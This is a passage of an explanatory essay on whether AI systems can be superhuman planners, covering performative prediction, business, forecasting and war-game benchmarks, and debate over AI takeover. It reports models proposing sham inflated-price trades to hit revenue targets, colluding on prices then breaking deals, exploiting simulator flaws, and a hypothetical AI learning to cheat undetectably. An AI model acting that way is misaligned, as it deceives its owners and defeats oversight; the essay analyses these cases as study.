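Here $\epsilon$ is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ is the most the slope of the loss can change for each unit of shift in the data, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, which limits how far the best model moves. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the rent example with squared errors, $\beta/\gamma$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is the absolute value of $k$, so the ratio is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If the ratio is above 1, retraining can fail to converge.

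A forecaster who models the reaction can do much better than one who only retrains. In the second case, the forecast fell by 15 points between the first two years and the outcome rose by 22.5, from which the forecaster can work out that $k$ is −1.5 and the right forecast is 4. The calculation is easy because there is only one forecast and the reaction is linear and fixed. With many linked forecasts, it can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when the ratio is only slightly above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, although this too is a worst-case result.

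### Learning from the whole record

The forecaster can also reduce the swings without knowing $k$ by publishing the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. With $k = -1.5$ and the same first forecast, the forecasts are 10, −5, 6.25, 4.4, 4.1 and 4.07, and they keep approaching 4.

Averaging is a no-regret method, like the ones that players can use against opponents they can't predict. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that any such method leads to stability, however people react, if the forecaster may choose at random among the models used so far. Such a random choice is called a mixture. After $T$ rounds, no single model would beat the mixture by more than

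$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

on average, on the data that the mixture itself produces.

The proof treats the public as an opponent. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees the forecaster's model before choosing the data, and people who react to a forecast are a milder case. The guarantee therefore covers the data from all $T$ rounds. Picking one of the $T$ models at random produces, on average, the same kind of data as those rounds, because chance differences cancel out. The argument also holds when people react to the whole history of forecasts or when several forecasters influence the same outcome.

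A forecaster needs randomness when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Suppose a city opens a relief road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent. A jam never happens when the road is open and always happens when it is closed, so no single forecast can be correct. A forecaster who uses only the latest day's data alternates between forecasting 0 and 100 per cent. If the forecaster instead averages all past days, the forecast approaches 50 per cent and jams occur on about half the days.

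These methods need many rounds, and each round means releasing a new forecast or model and waiting for people to react. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the same two researchers observe that a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method needs far fewer releases, roughly in proportion to

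$$d\,\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. They also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. This supports the premise that other people's reactions limit how fast a planner can improve its model. A navigation app can release forecasts every few minutes, but the delivery firm enters its new city once.

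### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

The forecaster who settles near 50 per cent is right about how often jams occur, but the city would prefer to have none. A forecast of 51 per cent every day would achieve that because the relief road would always open, although the forecast would be wrong every time.

More than one forecast may also be self-fulfilling. Merton's bank will survive or fail depending on which everyone expects, so either forecast would be accurate if everyone believed it. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecast in which depositors keep their savings.

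A stable forecast can even be the least accurate choice. In Perdomo's example, an event's true probability is 0.01 higher than a forecast of up to 0.5, and 0.01 lower than a forecast above 0.5. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is right on average and has no reason to change. But the event is then close to a coin toss, so the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the forecaster always said 0, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time, and the error would be 0.01.

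The forecaster can't discover this from the data, which show only what happens under the current forecasts. The planner who settled at 10 per cent inflation had the same problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

### Secrecy, size and steering

A planner can avoid much of this feedback by keeping its forecasts private. If the delivery firm expects rents to rise and tells nobody, its forecast doesn't affect them. Secrecy protects the firm less once it acts, because its rival watches its leases and job advertisements. Renting one warehouse will hardly affect rents even if everyone knows the firm's reasons, but renting a third of the city's space will raise them even if the firm hides its reasons well.

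The number of people who act on a forecast also matters. Suppose $k$ is −1.5 when every developer in the city follows the forecast, and shrinks in proportion as fewer do. If only a fifth follow it, $k$ is −0.3 and simple retraining settles at about 7.7 per cent. Once two thirds follow it, retraining stops converging. An accurate forecaster can therefore attract so many followers that its retraining no longer converges. An AI system that privately advises hundreds of small firms may have the same problem, since their combined reactions could move the market.

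Influence also gives a planner a second way to succeed. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a new model $\theta$ into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The planner can reduce the first part by learning, or fitting the world as it is, and the part in square brackets by steering, or moving people towards behavior that suits the model better. A planner with little influence can mostly ignore steering, because Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. Steering may matter more than learning for a planner with a lot of influence.

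A planner can also choose its forecasts to serve goals other than accuracy. With $k = -1.5$, a forecaster who wanted rents to rise by only 1 per cent could announce a rise of 6 per cent. But the forecast would be false, and developers who noticed would stop trusting it, which would change $k$. Steering works better if the planner can make its announcement true. A government that insures deposits can say that savers won't lose their money, and savers who believe it have no reason to start a run. Similarly, a large firm could hold rents down by committing to build its own warehouses.

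To steer, a planner must predict how people will react to forecasts and actions it hasn't tried. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, a planner with a good simulation of those reactions can retrain inside it as often as needed, but one without it has to wait for people to adapt, which takes hours for traffic and possibly years for loan applicants. The researchers know of no dataset that records how real people responded to a series of different models. Experiments in this research area use invented reactions, often added to real data, so they can test a method for dealing with a given reaction but can't show how developers in a particular city would respond to a forecast.

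## How AI systems perform at open-ended strategic tasks

A more direct way to judge AI systems as planners is to give them open-ended tasks. In late 2026 AI systems diagnose hard simulated cases far more accurately than doctors and forecast world events about as well as the best people. They run simulated companies with mixed results. They also play simulated wars, but nobody has a good way to tell how well. These tasks meet the five conditions for solvers' success to different degrees, so they provide a rough test of whether performance falls when the conditions are less fully met.

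### Choosing what to find out

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians had to decide what to ask simulated patients and which tests to order. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

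*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that a 2025 version had already diagnosed up to 85 per cent of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, in a comparison using 304 cases and 21 doctors. It also reached the diagnosis at lower cost, so it wasn't simply ordering every test. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. The emergency cases partly answer this, since the system's lead shrank from 47 points to 33 but was still large.

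These cases met most of the conditions. Each had a known diagnosis to check against, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and no one was working against the doctor. Medicine also supplies a long list of possible diseases. But the system had to work out which facts were worth uncovering, as the delivery firm must when it investigates its rival, though the rival may also try to mislead the firm.

### Forecasting world events

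ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Every question has a yes-or-no answer. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $f$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the forecaster's Brier score is

$$(f-o)^2,$$

so lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. Half of the overall result comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which are taken from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

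Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 points ahead and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test for a difference between its overall accuracy and theirs gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal skill but do not prove it.

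The evidence on the human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they worked under severe time pressure and without teams, although research has found that working in teams improves their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to emphasise this, but the objection is reasonable.

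Market prices are another complication, because a price already summarises many people's judgment. When GPT-4.5 received the prices with its questions, it submitted the exact market price as its forecast on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market.

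A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human scores, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability $b$ and the people gave it $p$, the bots score

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{p}.$$

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots averaged a score of −0.26 against ten professional forecasters, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20, meaning the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the site's open summer competition on 20 August.

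#### Longer horizons and "what if" questions

ForecastBench's questions cover events one week to ten years ahead, but most of the questions with known answers so far are short-range. None of these comparisons breaks down human and AI scores by forecast horizon. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034, so the results provide little evidence of how well an AI would judge a ten-year warehouse lease.

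A planner also needs to know what would happen if it took a given action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, though they had no new measurements.

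Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, new depots may tend to make money because firms open them where demand is already rising, so their success doesn't show that a depot would make money elsewhere. Alexander knows of no studies of how well AI systems separate cause from coincidence in their forecasts.

Forecasters of both kinds also do badly when the past is a poor guide to the future. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months.

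Forecasting has no simulator and the answers arrive late, but forecasts are easy to check once they do, and mistakes do little harm. Tournament forecasts also hardly ever affect the events they predict, and someone else has already chosen the question and listed the possible answers. Good Judgment says that in its trials, language models still had trouble writing useful questions, for instance because they assumed data that didn't exist. It gives no success rates, so this is weaker evidence than the forecasting scores.

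### Running a business

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 language models each run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It can't see what customers would pay or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and complaints on simulated social media.

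Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Each also went bankrupt in at least one of its three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two. A simple program with fixed prices and a few target customer groups made $15.8 million.

The comparison with the simple program isn't quite fair. The researchers chose its settings by trying different combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while the language models had no chance to practice beforehand. The program's success may therefore reflect the value of having a simulator as much as the models' weakness at business.

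With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the manager, the researchers also varied the competitor. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing one condition on its own. But a company without competition keeps more customers even if its management is no better, so the higher profits don't show that the model made better decisions. The competitor was also fairly crude. It raised customers' expectations on a preset schedule and in response to the company's improvements, but it didn't adapt to the manager's habits.

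Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't help, as no model finished above its starting balance. Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to coordinate decisions even toward a short-term goal. A new company may also spend more than it earns in its first 50 days, whoever manages it.

#### Rivals that negotiate

The competitors are more capable in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), where two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade coffee for 90 simulated days. The language model being tested runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Every firm gets the basic rules, but a roaster has to learn from experience that one of the farmers often delivers late.

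| Who ran the roaster | Average net income over three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| Simple rule-based program | $3,163 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |
| Program that does nothing | −$2,806 |

The best model earned five times as much as the rule-based program, mostly by buying beans more cheaply and selling at higher prices. So a language model can do well even when its rivals react. Sugiura and colleagues didn't use human rivals in this comparison, though, and a person might have found ways to exploit the models.

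A second experiment gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods to each other at inflated prices so that both could record more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, but other models often agreed. The plan met the stated goal but did nothing the owners of a real company would want.

#### Vending machines, simulated and real

Vending-Bench has a language model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Its current version includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

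Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the supplier and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. An AI manager could score well by exploiting this fault in the simulation, just as a search can exploit a faulty model. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a tension between realism and ease of scoring. Real markets have hidden facts, changing conditions and no single correct course of action. A simulation without these features is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business difficult.

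In Project Vend, Anthropic let a language model called Claudius run a real shop in its office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In the second phase, with newer models, better tools and more locations, Claudius rarely had a losing week. Customers could still manipulate it, and it still made legal mistakes.

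Anthropic changed the models and the setup together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The shop also gets frequent feedback, and one bad sale costs little. Agents did worse at longer financial planning in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), where only 16 per cent of runs survived a simulated 132 months. That test covered 11 models from before March 2026, and larger models weren't reliably better.

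### War games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the crises (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). At least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent (Panda and Reddie, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026). Claude won 67 per cent of its games (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

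Those wins came against two other language models, under rules that a researcher wrote. They show which model did best in this game, but nobody can check whether the same choices would have been wise in a real crisis. All three models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

Other studies compare language models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with 107 national security experts in an early version and 214 in a later one. It found broad agreement between people and models but significant differences in particular actions. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a committee of people and a committee played entirely by GPT-4 each managed a crisis over a disabled American destroyer near Taiwan. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations,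 partly by how closely the models' choices matched people's.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of strategic skill, because a model that made better decisions than the experts would also disagree with them and score worse. In Stratego, researchers could test whether the program was better than the champion by having them play each other, because the rules determine who wins. A crisis simulation also has rules, but its results matter only as far as those rules resemble the world.

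### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead, according to Калинин's summary of its investigation in the magazine Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026).

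US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds.

The causes are disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but even if one did, that person may not have had the time or information to notice the mistake.

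No official findings are available to resolve this. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were asking for the findings. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

If the records were out of date, the software could have contributed to the harm without making any errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are wrong. Striking 1,000 targets in a day instead of 100 raises the expected number of wrong strikes that day from one to ten, unless people check the list more carefully as the pace rises. Faster processing would then do harm because the model it relies on is wrong. But the public evidence doesn't establish how much the data, the software and the users' decisions each contributed to the failure, and selecting targets is only a small part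 of military strategy.

### Does performance fall as the conditions disappear?

The table compares the tasks that produced a measurable result.

| Task | Simulator | Cheap checking | Passive environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Yes, simulated patients | Yes | Yes | Far better than physicians |
| Short-range forecasting | No | Yes, after the event | Mostly | About level with top forecasters |
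| CEO-Bench | Yes, but no rehearsals | Only of the final balance | No, a simple competitor reacts | Worse than a tuned rule |
| CoffeeBench | Yes, but no rehearsals | Only of the final profit | No, five firms negotiate | The best models far outdid a simple rule |
| Project Vend | No | Yes, of weekly profit | No, some customers trick it | Losses, then mostly profits |
| Nuclear crises | Yes, of unknown realism | Only of who won the game | No, the other side reacts | Wins against other models only |

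AI most clearly outperformed people at diagnosis, where all three conditions held. That fits the argument that these conditions matter, but the table can't prove it, because the tasks differ in many other ways and the researchers used different models and comparison groups. Success is also easier to demonstrate when results are easy to check, so AI may be better at crisis management than anyone has been able to show.

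Some results don't fit a simple decline. The best models did better against CoffeeBench's negotiating rivals than CEO-Bench's models did against a cruder competitor, although the two benchmarks used different rule-based programs and CoffeeBench tested newer models. Metaculus bots also went from clearly worse than professionals to roughly level with them in about a year, without a simulator of world events. Better models and software can evidently make up for some of what is missing.

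The business results are also hard to interpret because neither *CEO-Bench* nor *CoffeeBench* includes human managers in its main comparison. Human managers don't have a simulator or quick feedback either, so a model that loses to a tuned rule might still beat most people.

A better test would use one task and remove one condition at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on something similar with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Alexander explains that researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what that change causes. They can then compare AI's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts in the same world. But Freeciv's rules are fixed, so it can't test how well AI handles an event that nobody put in the game.

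## Would a superhuman planner be a superhuman strategist?

Tests of current systems can't settle what a much stronger planner could do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop: hacking, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity, improving AI itself, and "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans for distant goals.

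The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that strategizing will be among its great strengths. They distinguish goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before building it, but a company can't be confident in a ten-year strategy until it has carried out the strategy.

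Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human executive can understand and check. An AI executive might have a plan that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like some queen sacrifices in chess, and the owners would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to dominate an unaided human one, but an AI executive to have little or no advantage. They present this as more likely than not.

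### How far ahead can anyone see?

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that skill at processing information helps less as the planning horizon grows. Elaborate weather models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple ones, but the gap narrows with each further day ahead, and eventually nothing beats the seasonal average. They expect business and politics to behave much the same way, because so many people interact and small differences at the start can have large effects.

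A simple formula shows how severe this could be. If a forecast starts with an error of $e$, the error doubles every $d$ months, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches $E$, then it is useful for

$$d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

months. Suppose the delivery firm's estimate of its rival's sales is off by 1 per cent, the error doubles every month, and the forecast is useless at 32 per cent. It then lasts five months. An AI that starts with a thousandth of the error can see about 15 months ahead, so a thousandfold improvement gains only ten months.

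Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that the world doesn't keep returning to an average as the weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries, so an early lead in either may last. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of the predictable part of such trends, and that the rest is mostly noise in the long run. That seems right about the trends, but it doesn't show that an early lead disappears. Ten extra months of foresight could also be a large advantage over a rival who sees only five months ahead.

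A strategist may not need to predict events far ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, cites a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a driver on an icy road can't predict the car's path a mile ahead but can keep correcting it.

Keeping options open works in a similar way. Say the firm's rival is equally likely to cut its prices or keep them. With the profits assumed earlier for the two cities, ten years in the larger city would earn the firm 20 million on average, and ten years in the smaller one 30 million. But suppose the firm can rent in the larger city for one year at an extra cost of 1 million, see how the rival reacts, and then stay or move to the smaller city for free. It would earn 1 million on average in the first year and 6.5 million in each of the other nine. The total is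 59.5 million, almost double what it would earn by choosing the smaller city at the start, even though its forecasts are no better.

People can also rent for a year, so a short lease helps an AI outdo them only if it reads the rival's reaction better or responds sooner. A clever rival might also wait to cut its prices until the firm has signed a long lease. But short leases turn one ten-year decision into a series of short-term ones, the kind Barak and Edelman expect AI to make well. Skill at short-term tasks may therefore be more useful to a strategist than their distinction implies.

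### The test scores of Swedish executives

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance test results, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations. The table gives average cognitive scores in standard deviations above the general average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
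| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent in intelligence, about three standard deviations above average. But chief executives score lower than doctors, even though the heads of companies with 250 or more employees earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates when they pay executives so much.

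The inference is weak. Suppose success depends on the sum of $k$ independent and equally important traits, such as energy, charm, patience and cognitive ability, and that chief executives are three standard deviations above average on the total. Their average score on any one trait is then

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is 0.87 for 12 traits, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large Swedish companies. Yet in this example extra cognitive ability never stops helping. Someone who matched these executives on the other 11 traits but was ten standard deviations above average in cognitive ability would score 5.6 on the total, which about one person in 100 million would reach. The Swedish scores also rise with the size of the company, which is what one would expect if ability matters more in bigger jobs.

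Edelman, who posts on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that the point about executives "might be the weakest in the article". He added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, which was a major reason he was uncertain about the thesis. But he suggested that even if cleverer executives would do better, an ordinary executive with advanced short-term AI might gain just as much.

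### Practice without resets

AlphaZero could try a move, see what followed and return to the same position, and Barak and Edelman point out that nobody can do this with a company or a country. They add that learning from rewards gets harder as the reward moves further away. If each step has a probability $q$ of leading to a dead end, the chance that an attempt of $H$ steps produces a useful signal is

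$$(1-q)^H.$$

With $q$ at 5 per cent, that is 36 per cent for 20 steps and 0.6 per cent for 100.

Progress since 2022 has overtaken some of what Barak and Edelman built on this. They wrote then that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. By May 2026, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, called purpose-built environments for reinforcement learning a major driver of AI progress. Barak and Edelman also expected training to determine many of an AI's basic abilities, leaving less to learn on the job, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. They saw little or no evidence that an AI executive could benefit from elaborate strategies, yet the best language models now far outdo a simple rule at running a simulated coffee roaster. Their point about resets still applies to real businesses, however.

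Reed applies the argument to current AI. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most valuable tasks they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains programmers' actual work, shared on sites such as GitHub, but for other kinds of work it mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of fundraising by a young company). Training an AI on business books is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

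Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed argues that simulation doesn't help either, because customers reveal many of their preferences only when somebody offers them something, so a simulator can't include them beforehand. Researchers also couldn't perfect a method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed gives the example of spending weeks preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours, and finding the plan useless within five minutes.

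Reed warns that the essay's claims are bombastic, and it is too strict about the need for practice. The newest models solve games they have never played, so some skills carry over to new tasks. Even if Reed is right, the need for practice would delay a superhuman strategist but would not necessarily limit how good it could become. Reed expects AI to get the missing practice by working throughout the economy, where it would have an advantage over any executive. Gwern points out that training a champion Go player takes 15 years or more, while a program can be copied. One AI working for a thousand firms could see more market entries in a year than an executive sees in a career, if the firms let it pool what it learned.

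### Judgment in war and business

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of two things prediction needs, good data and judgment (deciding what matters and why). Both tend to be lacking in war, and enemies have every reason to corrupt the data and confuse the judgment. They therefore expected AI to make people more important in war. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen went further in 2023, arguing that machine learning generalises from past cases, while commanders need abduction, which is finding the most plausible explanation for a puzzling observation. They argued that more data or computing power would not enable machine learning to do this.

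McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, makes a related argument about business. Language models favour what is common in their training text, so they are excellent at summarising documents or applying a standard framework to a company, but worse at causal reasoning and abduction. On tests of abduction, the best models were on average 20 to 30 per cent behind people. McBride argues that the way language models are built prevents them from making strategic breakthroughs.

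This evidence has quickly become dated. Many of McBride's examples come from a 2023 study in which models could shift each letter of a text by 13 places, a common puzzle, but not by two. GPT-6 Astra's more recent success at working out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3 looks much like abduction. Hunter and Bowen's claim that more computing power and data can't produce abduction is now hard to defend, at least for small games with fixed rules. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better because it concerns how war affects information, which doesn't depend on the machine's abilities.

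Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, present both sides of a debate among business scholars and others. Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy because it learns from the past, while a strategist has to form theories about the future. He argues that an AI trained on everything written by 1633 would have called Galileo's theory wrong. He also cites a study of venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. Those who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies resembling past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare major successes.

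That study is a useful warning about prediction tools, but Felin's general claim is too broad. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released in November was not in any training text. In mathematics, though, a machine can check whether a new idea works.

Felipe Csaszar builds the opposing case on this difference. He thinks AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, for example by scoring forecasts of how a product launch will turn out. An AI could then generate and compare millions of business plans, much as a chess program makes up for a rough evaluation by searching widely. Csaszar notes that experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up program. But these ratings don't show whether the plans would make money, and searching through millions of plans with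 a rough score invites the optimizer's curse. The introduction to the same journal issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but when they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Those agents were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

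Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to set the pace of change even if AI becomes very capable. An AI might design a drug in a day, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat such delays as something to study and shorten.

### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have powerful AI systems with short-term goals. It would need to beat people who can use other AI systems to write secure software, check plans and watch for attacks. They argue that AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than all other systems in several important fields.

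Chess is a discouraging precedent for keeping a human on the team. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Gwern reports that this was also true of Go by 2018. A human executive might likewise become the weak part of the team, especially if decisions have to be made faster than a person can read the advice. But unlike a chess player, whose goal is given, an executive also represents the owners' goals, and doing that doesn't depend on being a better planner.

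The comparison also assumes that the AI helping people is loyal. One critic on LessWrong argued that it might join the other side instead, and that short-term AI could acquire long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company discovers that its AI faked results months earlier and trains it not to. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will discover later, which requires thinking further ahead. Edelman replied that companies would notice such problems because they would suffer much of the harm. He also argued that such deception would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat the thesis, since people need only some trustworthy systems.

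Organisations might not put an AI in charge even if it were a good strategist. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would trust one blindly, because even human executives are hard to evaluate. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans models organisations mathematically, on the related assumption that AI does well where data are plentiful but has trouble gaining credibility where decisions depend on judgment.

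An AI also doesn't need to be a perfect strategist to win. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. In the debate among business scholars, Karim Lakhani similarly objects to comparing AI with an ideal reasoner, because executives rarely use formal game theory and even experts make many mistakes. In one study he cites, dentists missed about half of all cavities.

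The relative standard helps an AI when its opponents are unaided people. If the opponents have equally good AI, the standard helps neither side, and the result depends on what else each side has, such as money, allies or private information.

### Small advantages that add up

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against a different claim, that computationally hard problems will keep AI from getting far ahead of people. Its point that small advantages can accumulate also applies to strategy. For example, a chess program rated 3358 should score about 94 per cent against a player with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. If that is its chance of winning each game, it will win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

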